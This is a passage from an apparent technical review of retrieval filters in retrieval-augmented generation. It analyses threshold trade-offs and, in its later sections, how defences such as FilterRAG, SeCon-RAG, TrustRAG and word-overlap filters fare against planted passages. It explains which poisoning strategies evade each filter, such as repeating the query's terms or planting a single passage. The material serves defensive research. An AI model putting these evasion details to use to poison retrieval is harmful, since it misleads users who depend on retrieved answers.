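Whether the threshold of 0.8 is worth using depends on how often the passages are false and how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Hwang and colleagues do not calculate this, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose every question has relevant passages, and for a share *m* of questions they are false. A right answer is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth 0, and a misinformation-driven error costs *c*. Let *L* be the percentage points of right answers lost on factual passages when the setting becomes stricter, and *G* the percentage points of errors avoided on false ones. The stricter setting loses (1 − *m*)*L* and gains *mcG*. These are equal when

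*m* = *L* / (*L* + *cG*).

For Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, going from no filter to 0.8 gives *L* = 80.36 − 68.22 = 12.14 and *G* = 87.63 − 82.32 = 5.31. If *c* is 1, the break-even share is 12.14/17.45, or about 70%. The strict setting pays only if more than 70% of the questions have false passages. The other figures come from the same calculation:

| Question set | Llama3-8B, *c* = 1 | Llama3-8B, *c* = 5 | GPT-4o-mini, *c* = 1 | GPT-4o-mini, *c* = 5 |
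|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 70% | 31% | 66% | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 15% | 56% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 14% | 49% | 16% |

Even when an error is five times as bad as a right answer is good, the break-even share is at least 14%. Few collections are likely to be that unreliable across all questions, although an attacker can make nearly all the passages false for a few chosen questions. If only 1% of questions had false passages, *c* would have to be about 226 on Natural Questions, 86 on TriviaQA and 81 on HotpotQA for Llama3-8B to break even.

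Comparing a strict threshold only with no filter can hide the fact that a looser threshold would work better. For Llama3-8B on TriviaQA with *c* = 1, going from no filter to a threshold of 0.1 breaks even when 30% of the questions have false passages, but going from 0.1 to 0.8 breaks even at 53%. If 40% of the questions had false passages, 0.1 would be worth using and 0.8 would be too strict. On Natural Questions, the first step has the higher break-even point, at 83% compared with 65% for the second, because the 0.1 threshold avoided only three misinformation-driven errors there.

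The formula also ignores questions with irrelevant passages, treats an abstention as harmless, and assumes that no other source can supply the answer. It leaves out invented answers and the right answers that the model gave despite false passages. Counting both, and giving an invented answer the same weight as an error caused by misinformation, lowers Llama3-8B's break-even shares at *c* = 1 to 59%, 45% and 34%. At *c* = 5, the strict setting would then be the better choice on Natural Questions and HotpotQA even if every passage were true, because it removes enough invented answers.

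The grading may partly explain that last result. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer, so some of the "invented" answers to questions with factual passages were probably right but worded differently. The small counts add to the uncertainty. If the strict setting had avoided 12 errors on Natural Questions instead of 21, the original break-even share at *c* = 1 would have been 80% instead of 70%. If it had avoided 30, the share would have been 62%.

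### Sharp drops and settings that change nothing

RA-RAG's right answers fell fairly steadily as the threshold rose, but with a similarity threshold the loss can be sudden. *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,606 questions, in which the unmodified system answered 619 correctly. A threshold of 0.68 made no significant difference, and 0.78 improved accuracy by 1.7%, or about ten more right answers. At 0.88, accuracy fell by 71.3%, to about 178 right answers. Someone who tested only 0.68 and 0.78 might have concluded that a higher threshold was safe.

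The value of the threshold is a poor guide to how much text a filter removes. *ReAG* (2025), a system for answering questions about images, uses a critic model that gives each passage a probability of being relevant. The best threshold was low, at 0.1, but in one configuration the critic still cut the average number of passages from 128.6 to 5.7, so most of the passages must have scored below 0.1.

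A threshold can also have no effect because a later step discards the same text. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) tested a threshold on a word-matching score, using 75 questions about long records of past conversations. The threshold removed 96 of 1,192 candidate passages, but the prompt's size limit left room for only 291 of the rest, compared with 292 without the threshold. The prompts were identical for 74 of the 75 questions, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Of four useful passages that did not reach the model, the threshold removed one and the size limit removed three.

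A score that predicts whether the answer is right can give a much better trade-off between right answers lost and wrong answers avoided than one that measures support. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) tests a system that answers only if such a score is above a threshold. As the threshold rose from 0.05 to 0.30, the share of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 84.0% to 74.3%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 27.1% to 21.0%. As a share of all questions, right answers fell by 2.5 percentage points and wrong answers by 7.2. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they fell by 2.9 and 12.6 points. The questions and passages differ from RA-RAG's, so the figures are not directly comparable. But both trade-offs would be worthwhile even if avoiding a wrong answer were worth only half as much as giving a right one.

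### Falling back on the model's memory

Yoran and colleagues' entailment filter falls back on the answer the model gives without retrieval, rather than abstaining. A mistaken removal therefore does no harm if the model can answer correctly without retrieval, but otherwise it can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The experiments tested Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions and four sets of multi-step questions. The model received either the top Google result or a passage retrieved for a different question. The scores below come from a version of the prompt whose worked examples included both good and poor search results. The measures differ between question sets, so scores are comparable only within a row.

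| Question set | No retrieval | Top result, no filter | Top result, filter | Random passage, no filter | Random passage, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

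Random passages lowered the scores by an average of 14 points, and the filter removed almost all of that harm. It also helped on StrategyQA and Fermi, where even the top search result did more harm than good. A single page seldom has the answer to the questions in these sets, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could lift a rhinoceros.

Where search worked, the filter reduced the gain from retrieval. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the top result raised the score by 21.1 points without the filter and by 7.0 with it. On Natural Questions, the filter reduced the gain from 11.0 points to 7.4. If some questions received a random passage and the rest received the top result, the scores with and without the filter would be equal when about 33% of the passages were random on Natural Questions, and 49% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

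Filtering does less harm to a model that can answer more questions from memory. Llama-2-70B scored 38.4 on Natural Questions without retrieval, nearly nine points more than the smaller model. The filter raised its score from 41.2 to 42.0 with the top search result, and from 31.0 to 38.0 with a random passage.

A different threshold would not have helped much on Natural Questions. Yoran and colleagues grouped the questions by entailment probability and measured how much the top search result improved accuracy in each group. The gain was 11 percentage points both when the probability was below a third and when it was above two thirds, so the score did not show where retrieval helped. The score was more informative on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the gain was 12 points in the low group and 55 in the high one. But 83% of the questions were in the low group, so a threshold that excluded them would have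 lost more than half of the total improvement.

Training the model to cope with bad passages avoided much of this trade-off. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 questions per dataset, with a mixture of good, poor and random passages. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the trained model scored 66.9 with the top search result and 41.6 with a random passage. A model trained without passages scored 42.2 when it answered from memory, so the random text did almost no harm. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models lack.

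### Why questions with several steps suffer most

To find out why the filter rejected useful passages, Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases from each dataset in which the entailment probability was low but retrieval had led to the right answer. In about half, the inference model was wrong, and the passages did support the generated text. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the intermediate steps were correct, but the passages did not directly entail them. The model that generated the answer had probably combined the passages with facts it had learned in training.

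A better inference model could therefore fix only about half of these rejections. The rest come from the rule, which requires the text to state information that the answering model can partly supply.

Questions with several steps give both problems more chances to occur, because the filter rejects the retrieved text if any step fails. Suppose the inference model has an 80% chance of accepting each step that it should, independently of the other steps. It would then accept 64% of good two-step answers and 41% of good four-step ones. A looser threshold for each step would reject fewer good answers but accept more unsupported steps.

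Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, tested a stricter design that scores each passage separately. One question asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. A passage about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a passage about Temple names the post. Neither passage answers the question alone, and the passage about Temple doesn't mention the film or the character.

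The filter turned each question into a statement with the answer left vague, and kept passages that entailed it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and five retrieved passages, it lowered the share of exactly correct answers on all three question sets:

| Question set | No filter | Entailment filter | Only the needed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.0% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.0% | 27.8% | 42.2% |
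| MuSiQue, two-step questions | 20.9% | 9.7% | 40.9% |

The last column shows that removing unneeded passages can help a great deal if the filter identifies them correctly. This filter kept an average of 1.2 passages per question, and only 35% to 46% of the needed passages reached the model, compared with 74% to 92% without filtering.

Changing the threshold made little difference because almost all the scores were close to zero. On HotpotQA, a threshold of 0.10 already rejected 84% of the passages that contained the answer. Raising it to 0.75 removed another 2.7 percentage points of the unneeded passages and another 4.0 points of the needed ones. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for a score no better than chance, was 0.643 on HotpotQA and 0.523 on 2WikiMultihopQA. It was 0.927 on SQuAD, where a single passage can answer each question, so the inference model itself was adequate.

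Kumar found two changes that improved the scores. The first was to score the needed passages together. On HotpotQA, with the right answer included in the statement, the average entailment probability was 0.103 for a needed passage alone and 0.560 when it was combined with the other needed passage. The second was to replace the original question with the smaller question for each step. For later steps in MuSiQue, this raised the AUROC from 0.546 to 0.840 when people wrote the smaller questions, but only to 0.637 when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them after reading the top passage. Kumar did not test whether the second change improves the final answers. It may not be enough, because Yoran and colleagues already checked each intermediate question and still lost two thirds of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA.

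The loss tended to grow with the size of the answering model. On HotpotQA, the entailment filter was 4.6 percentage points behind the best practical alternative with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, and 19.4 points behind with one of 3 billion. The smallest model could rarely answer even with the right passages, so removing them made little difference. All three models are very small by current standards, and the trend might change for a model that can answer many of the questions from memory.

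### Newer models

Llama-2-13B was released in 2023, and Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini in 2024. No one seems to have published a repeat of either threshold experiment on a current model, but newer tests suggest which results still apply.

Unrelated text now does little harm to some models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added either a random document or a "hard negative" to questions from several benchmarks. Hard negatives are texts that a language model wrote to resemble useful material for the question without helping to answer it. These are the scores on two of the benchmarks:

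| Model | MultihopRAG: nothing added | Random document | Hard negative | MuSiQue: nothing added | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

A filter that removed every random document would recover only two or three points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, whereas the entailment filter recovered an average of 14 for Llama-2-13B. Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 50 points to text that looks relevant, which a relevance filter is much less likely to catch. The benefit still varies between models, as DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points to random documents on MultihopRAG. *IRB* (2026) found that reasoning models coped better than others when retrieval failed, because they could discard plainly unhelpful text and use what they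 had learned in training.

Newer models still answer many questions that they should decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 40 model configurations and found an average correct abstention rate of 56.4% with one round of retrieval and 46.4% when the model could search repeatedly. A loose support check, such as RA-RAG's threshold of 0.1, could catch some of the answers that the models should have withheld.

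*DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents, which search for several documents before answering. A single misleading document cut accuracy by between 66.0 and 87.7 percentage points for the four models that did well without it. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, although it had retrieved the true information for every question. Removing false text could therefore still help a lot, but a stricter support threshold would provide little of that benefit if the misleading document supports the wrong answer.

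More reasoning does not reliably help a model reject false text either. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) gave models medical questions with misleading material. GPT-5.4 followed one type of this material in 39.6% of cases without reasoning and 36.1% with a medium amount. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same type in 61.7% of cases with little reasoning and 65.0% with a lot.

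Filters that reject answers the passages don't support probably discard more right answers when the model knows more. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on scientific questions with noisy retrieved text. Their answers were highly relevant and scored better on the official leaderboard than those of a system with corrective filtering, but they came mostly from the models' own knowledge and scored very low on support from the text. A filter like RA-RAG's would replace many such answers, including right ones, with "I don't know". An entailment filter that falls back on the model's own knowledge would probably keep most of the right ones, because the model would give much the same answer without the passages.

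## What threshold sweeps against planted passages show

The tests of RA-RAG and the entailment filter did not include an attacker trying to get passages in front of the model. Other researchers have planted passages in the collection and varied a filter's threshold. The results depended on the filter and the collection. In some tests, making the threshold stricter steadily reduced one kind of error and increased the other. In others, a middle value worked best, changing the threshold made almost no difference, or the filter failed at every value.

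Moving a threshold only affects passages whose scores lie between the old value and the new one. The result therefore depends on how many honest and planted passages score in that range. Suppose a filter removes passages that score at or above the threshold. The table gives four made-up examples, with the share of honest passages removed first and the share of planted passages second:

| Scores | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
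|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread, with planted passages somewhat higher | 10% / 40% | 30% / 70% | 60% / 95% |
| Overlapping only near 0.6 | 0% / 40% | 3% / 95% | 40% / 100% |
| Almost none between 0.4 and 0.8 | 1% / 97% | 1% / 98% | 2% / 98% |
| Equally high for honest and planted passages | 85% / 85% | 95% / 95% | 100% / 100% |

When the scores of honest and planted passages are widely spread, each stricter threshold removes more of both. If the scores overlap only near 0.6, that is the best threshold, and if almost no passage scores in the middle, any of the three will do. When honest passages score as high as planted ones, none of the thresholds is useful. Published sweeps show all four patterns, although the distribution of scores isn't always the only cause.

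### Word overlap on two collections

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues score a passage by how much of the query it repeats:

coverage = (total weight of the query's terms that appear in the passage) / (total weight of all the query's terms).

Rare terms count more than common ones. A lower threshold is stricter. The filter goes down a list of 50 candidates until ten have passed.

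Sung and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.25 to 0.95 on two collections. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, and NFCorpus has 3,633 documents on medicine and nutrition and 323 queries. For each query they planted five passages, which repeated either the whole query or four of its terms.

They measured what reached the top ten results and did not have a model answer the queries. Exposure is the share of queries for which at least one of the five planted passages reached the top ten. They measured the harm to honest retrieval with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the ranking. In its simplest form, a relevant document in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. nDCG@10 is the total for the first ten results divided by the highest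 total any ordering could reach.

If a query has one relevant document and it ranks first, nDCG@10 is 1. Five planted passages above it would push it to sixth place and lower the score to 0.36. Without a filter, the whole-query attack had about this effect on SciFact, lowering the average nDCG@10 from 0.465 to 0.183.

| Collection | Threshold | nDCG@10, nothing planted | Exposure, whole query repeated | Exposure, four terms repeated |
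|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | No filter | 0.465 | 100% | 94.0% |
| | 0.95 | 0.440 | 0% | 78.0% |
| | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0% | 5.3% |
| NFCorpus | No filter | 0.267 | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| | 0.95 | 0.134 | 0% | 22.3% |
| | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0% | 0.3% |

(The unfiltered four-term figures are for randomly chosen terms. The zeros at 0.40 follow from those at 0.95, because 0.40 is stricter.)

Against planted passages that repeated the whole query, a threshold of 0.95 removed all exposure on both SciFact and NFCorpus. It lowered clean nDCG by only 5% on SciFact but halved it on NFCorpus. Even with the planted passages present, nDCG on NFCorpus was lower with the filter (0.138) than without it (0.160), so by this measure the filter did more damage than the attack. But nDCG does not measure the harm a planted passage does once a model reads it.

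The difference between the collections probably comes from the length of their queries. SciFact queries had an average of 8.33 usable terms, compared with 2.48 for NFCorpus. If all terms had equal weight, an abstract with seven of a query's eight terms would have a coverage of 0.875, which is below a threshold of 0.95, so the filter would keep it. For a two-term query, any document that contains both terms has a coverage of 1, whether an attacker wrote it or it is about that subject. Many relevant documents in NFCorpus must therefore score as high as the planted ones.

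The four-term passages produced a steadier trade-off between exposure and clean nDCG. On SciFact, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.40 removed most of the exposure but also more than four fifths of the clean nDCG. With eight equally weighted query terms, a threshold of 0.40 removes every passage that contains four of them, which is likely to include most of the relevant ones. With a two-term query, it removes every passage that contains even one. At 0.95, exposure was lower on NFCorpus (22.3%) than on SciFact, but four terms were enough to cover the whole query for 90.7% of NFCorpus queries, so most of the "four-term" passages there were whole-query passages.

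Sung and colleagues found no threshold that worked well on both collections. They also caution that a threshold of 0.95 suits the whole-query attack exactly, so its success there does not show that the filter can detect planted text in general.

Jiao and colleagues tried fixed thresholds for GuardRAG on MS MARCO and found a similar trade-off, though the filter removed fewer legitimate passages.

### FilterRAG's two sweeps

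Edemacu and colleagues varied two settings of FilterRAG that are easy to confuse. The removal threshold is the Freq-Density at which the filter drops a passage. The word-matching cut-off, used in calculating Freq-Density, is how similar two words must be to count as a match.

Both sweeps used 100 targeted questions from MS MARCO, with GPT-4 writing the answers. The filter received two planted and two honest passages for each question, and at most two of the survivors went to the model. These are the results for the removal threshold, where a lower number is stricter:

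| Removal threshold | Planted share of the context | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

With no filter and nothing planted, GPT-4 answered 85.1% of the questions correctly. Even then, 5% of its answers counted as the attacker's, because the grading only checked whether the attacker's answer appeared somewhere in the text. Measured against that 5% baseline, the attack had no measurable effect at a threshold of 0.1, where hardly any planted text reached the model. Accuracy was still 22.7 percentage points below the original 85.1%, and nearly all of that loss must come from the filter removing honest passages. Above 0.2, accuracy fell because more planted passages got through.

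Edemacu and colleagues don't report a false-removal rate, but the sweep roughly shows where the scores lie. Many genuine passages must score between 0.1 and 0.2, and most planted ones between 0.2 and 0.5. The two groups overlap mainly around 0.2, which is why that threshold does so much better than those on either side of it.

The peak also depends on what the researchers measured. Both errors lower accuracy under attack, so accuracy will usually peak between a setting that removes most honest passages and one that keeps most planted ones. The word-overlap filter has a similar peak on SciFact if we look only at nDCG under the whole-query attack. nDCG was 0.183 without a filter and 0.440 at a threshold of 0.95, and at 0.40 it was probably close to the clean figure of 0.082.

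Half of the passages FilterRAG scored were planted. With a lower planted share, the best removal threshold would probably be higher than 0.2.

For the word-matching sweep, the removal threshold was at its default of 0.2:

| Word-matching cut-off | Planted share of the context | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.5% | 26% | 62.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0% | 8% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 | 7.0% | 9% | 83.1% |
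| 0.7 | 6.5% | 9% | 83.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 7% | 76.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 5% | 49.7% |

At a matching cut-off of 1.0, only identical words match, so a planted passage that uses synonyms can score low enough to pass the filter. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 lets loosely related words match too, which raises the scores of passages whether or not they were planted. Suppose a passage has 50 different words, of which 6 match at a cut-off of 0.6 and 15 match at 0.4. If each matching word occurs once, lowering the cut-off raises the Freq-Density from 0.12 to 0.30, so a filter with a removal threshold of 0.2 keeps the passage at the higher cut-off but removes it at the lower one.

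Lowering the word-matching cut-off therefore has much the same effect as making the removal threshold stricter, and accuracy again peaks at a middle value. The best cut-off was 0.6, but accuracy varied by only 1.3 percentage points between 0.6 and 0.9. A developer who mistook 0.6 for the removal threshold would have almost no protection, because planted text already made up 76.5% of the context at a removal threshold of 0.5.

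The right removal threshold also depends on the small language model that drafts an answer from each passage. When Edemacu and colleagues replaced LLaMA-3 with LLaMA-2 in that role, planted passages' share of the context rose from 6.5% to 21.5%.

### Two filters that must agree

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines two filters and removes a passage only if both flag it. The cluster filter flags passages very close to the centre of their cluster. (The published formula has the threshold the wrong way round, but the pseudocode matches this description.) For the semantic filter, a language model lists the entities in a passage and the relations between them, then compares these with ten documents the researchers had checked by hand. The filter flags passages with low similarity to those documents. The language model then checks the surviving passages against the question, each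 other and its own knowledge.

Si and colleagues tested the cluster threshold at 0.86 and 0.90, and the semantic threshold at 0.2 and 0.4. They compared the two values of each threshold across two models, three question sets and three attack settings, making 18 comparisons per threshold. Neither accuracy nor the attack success rate changed by more than three percentage points in any comparison. They do not report how many genuine or planted passages the filters removed.

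They attribute this stability to the rule that both filters must agree. This makes sense for honest passages, because changing the cluster threshold only affects a passage if the semantic filter also flags it. If 5% of honest passages have cluster scores between 0.86 and 0.90, and the semantic filter flags a tenth of them, moving the threshold across that range affects 0.5% of honest passages.

The rule is a weaker explanation for the stable attack success rate. A good semantic filter flags most planted passages, so changing the cluster threshold would affect most of those that score between 0.86 and 0.90. Either few planted passages score in that range, or the later stage deals with those that get through.

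In a separate test with the model Mistral-12B, the attack success rate on HotpotQA at the highest level of planting was 8% for the complete system, 25% without the two filters, and 56% without the later stage. The later stage could therefore hide much of the effect of changing the filters' thresholds. Two nearby values per threshold are also too few to show how far the stable range extends.

Requiring agreement has a price, which is a higher miss rate. Suppose the filters miss shares *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> of planted passages, remove shares *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> of honest ones, and make their errors independently. Together, they have

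miss rate = *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>,

false-removal rate = *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>.

If all four shares are 10%, the combined filter removes 1% of honest passages but misses 19% of planted ones. Removing a passage when either filter flags it would instead remove 19% of honest passages and miss 1% of planted ones.

Real filters' errors are seldom independent, but a planted passage always survives the agreement rule if one filter keeps it. This is a particular weakness when an attacker plants a single passage, which cluster filters often miss. SeCon-RAG's results with Qwen-7B are consistent with this. The attack success rate was 2.3% to 4.5% at the highest level of planting, but 17.5% to 21.8% when only a fifth of the passages were planted.

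With Mistral-12B, the combination had a lower attack success rate than either filter alone in six of nine settings, which seems to contradict this reasoning. A combined filter that removes a passage only when both filters agree cannot remove a planted passage that either one would keep. The improvement must therefore come from the extra non-planted passages in the context, the later stage, or variation between runs.

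### TrustRAG on invented news

The first stage of TrustRAG removes groups of passages that are more similar to one another than a threshold allows, so a higher threshold removes fewer passages. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried ten thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,157 questions from *NeoQA* (2025), a benchmark built on invented news events so that a model can't answer from memory. They retrieved five passages for each question, first from a collection with no planted passages and then from one with ten planted per question.

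| Threshold | Nothing planted: passages removed | Nothing planted: correct answers | With planting: passages removed | With planting: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.9% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.40 | 97.9% | 4.3% | 76.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 97.9% | 4.9% | 76.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.80 | 97.1% | 4.8% | 74.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.90 | 86.8% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.99 | 63.9% | 12.6% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

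When no passages are planted, the removal figures are false-removal rates. The figures for tests with planted passages combine honest and planted passages, so they don't give a miss rate.

Without a filter, the model answered 29.1% of the questions correctly when nothing was planted. The highest accuracy with TrustRAG was 12.6%, at the loosest threshold. Even that setting removed nearly two thirds of the passages that were not planted and left an attack success rate of 25.0%. Stricter settings reduced the attack success rate to about 10%, but accuracy then fell close to the 3.3% the model achieved without retrieved text.

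The reason is that most questions had no passages left. If a question keeps one of its five passages, the filter has removed at most 80% of them, so the average can reach 97.9% only if at least 89% of the questions lost all five.

Between thresholds of 0.10 and 0.70, the results vary as little as SeCon-RAG's. The filter removed almost everything at both 0.30 and 0.40, so someone who compared only those two thresholds would see little difference.

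The honest articles in NeoQA are probably as similar to one another as planted passages often are. The test collection has 1,440 articles about 12 fictional timelines of ten events each, an average of 12 articles per event, so the five passages retrieved for a question may well all describe the same event. This may not be the whole explanation, because TrustRAG still removed most passages at a similarity threshold of 0.99, which separate news articles would seldom reach.

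The filter did much less damage on HotpotQA, where questions usually draw on articles about different subjects. With nothing planted, TrustRAG's default threshold of 0.88 removed 12.8% of the passages there, compared with 91.5% on NeoQA. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 49.1% to 43.7%. But Zhang and colleagues examined TrustRAG's logs in their own benchmark and found that the first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when none had been planted.

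This kind of failure can be hard to see on older question sets, because models can already answer many of the questions from their training. When Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, it answered 70% correctly without retrieval and 71% with clean retrieval. A filter that removed every passage would have lowered accuracy by about one percentage point there, compared with 26 on NeoQA.

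## Why passages that are relevant and wrong get through

A relevance score measures how well a passage's subject and wording fit the question, and a support score measures how well they fit an answer. Neither measures whether the passage is true. Suppose *Shameless* had come back in November 2018. The two passages about its return would read the same, so any score computed only from their text and the question would not change, even though the true and false passages would have swapped. To tell which is true, a filter needs information from elsewhere, such as the model's memory, the other passages or the source's record.

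Making a relevance filter stricter doesn't solve the problem of passages that are relevant but wrong. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages. Four are off-topic and score below 0.4, three are on topic but don't answer the question and score between 0.5 and 0.7, two are true and score 0.85 and 0.90, and one is false and scores 0.90.

| Threshold | Off-topic | No answer | True | False | False share of what survives |
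|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first two steps remove irrelevant text but leave the ratio of true to false passages unchanged at two to one. The last step makes the ratio worse by removing a true passage, which leaves one true and one false. How much the first two steps help depends on how much harm the discarded text would have done.

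### Near misses and random text

Off-topic text usually does less harm than text that almost answers the question. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, give the example of someone who asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse and gets a passage about the colour of his first wife's horse. They took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and gave each model the passage with the answer. They then added either near misses, which were the retriever's top-scoring passages without the answer, or random passages from Wikipedia. These are the shares of questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly when the right passage came last:

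| Passages added | Near misses | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

One near miss did far more harm than 18 random passages. Eight random passages even raised one model's accuracy, that of MPT-7B, from 21.5% to 29.1%. But these were small models from 2023 and earlier, compressed to save memory, and the benefit may not hold for other models. In the tests of Gemini-2.5-Pro, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 described earlier, a random document lowered every score.

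Cuconasu and colleagues found that near misses were no less harmful when they came from ADORE, a retriever trained to recognise near misses. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 40.7% with one of ADORE's near misses, 38.2% with two and 36.3% with four, each slightly lower than with the original retriever.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading each irrelevant passage is. They told a model to answer from the passage, or to give a fixed "no response" reply if it didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is

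DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − P("no response" | *q*, *p*),

so a value of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the model attempts an answer when it shouldn't. They excluded passages that contained or implied the right answer.

Amiraz and colleagues found that the average distracting effect was highest for the top-ranked passages and lower for those further down. Adding a reranker raised it among the top five. They also confirmed an earlier finding that stronger retrievers return more distracting passages. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage that gets past a good retriever and reranker must look very relevant, so it will probably look relevant to the answering model too.

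The next test put the right passage in the prompt along with either a weak distractor, with an effect below 0.2, or a strong one, with an effect above 0.8. These are the results on Natural Questions for three of the seven models:

| Model | Accuracy with right passage only | Points lost to weak distractor | Points lost to strong distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
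| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |

For the other four models, the loss from a strong distractor was also between 5.9 and 11.5 percentage points. A passage can cause this loss without making a false claim. One question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distractor written by a language model described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. Falcon-3-3B was also given the right passage, but still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

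Rerankers also move useful passages up, and *IRB* reports that reranking consistently made answers more accurate. But as retrieval improves, the irrelevant passages that remain are harder for a relevance filter to catch.

Training the answering model helps more than filtering does with passages that are relevant but wrong. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with strong distractors. When none of the passages contained the answer, its accuracy on other Natural Questions items rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Training on ordinary search results raised it only to about 20%.

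### How highly false passages rank

Most of those distractors were near misses, and a false passage can fit the question even better, because it supplies an answer. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, tested how a standard reranker treats three kinds of misleading passage, mostly written by a language model:

- A conflicting passage replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one.
- A negated passage names the right answer but denies it, as in "Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world."
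- An adversarial passage changes both the answer and its context, so that it describes a different subject.

For astronomy questions, they mixed these passages with 20 retrieved research abstracts. The table gives the average rank of each kind of passage among the 24, where 1 is the top.

| Passage | Average place |
|---|---|
| Negated | 2.7 |
| Conflicting | 3.6 |
| Abstract with the right answer | 6.4 |
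| Adversarial | 9.6 |

A filter that kept the top five passages would typically have kept the negated and conflicting ones and often dropped the abstract with the right answer. The adversarial passages ranked lowest, as expected for text about another subject, but there were only ten of them. On medical questions, negated and conflicting passages again ranked above the right one on average.

There were exceptions, such as BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where conflicting passages were on average about two thirds of the way down the list. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because the language model built each passage around a sentence that answers the question directly. Real abstracts cover more than one point, so one containing an honest mistake might not rank so high.

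A higher-ranked passage doesn't always do more harm. On 327 of the Natural Questions items, a language model's accuracy fell from 32.4% to 24.5% when a conflicting passage replaced one of the originals. When the replacement was a negated passage, accuracy rose to 54.7%. Won and colleagues suggest that the model picked up the right name from the negated passage and overlooked the denial.

A question that contains a mistake can also favour false passages. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tests rerankers on questions that include a user's misconception. A standard reranker had a top-five recall of 66.8% for the correcting evidence, compared with 77.8% for a reranker designed for such questions. When the rest of the question matched the correcting passage closely enough, the standard reranker still put that passage first.

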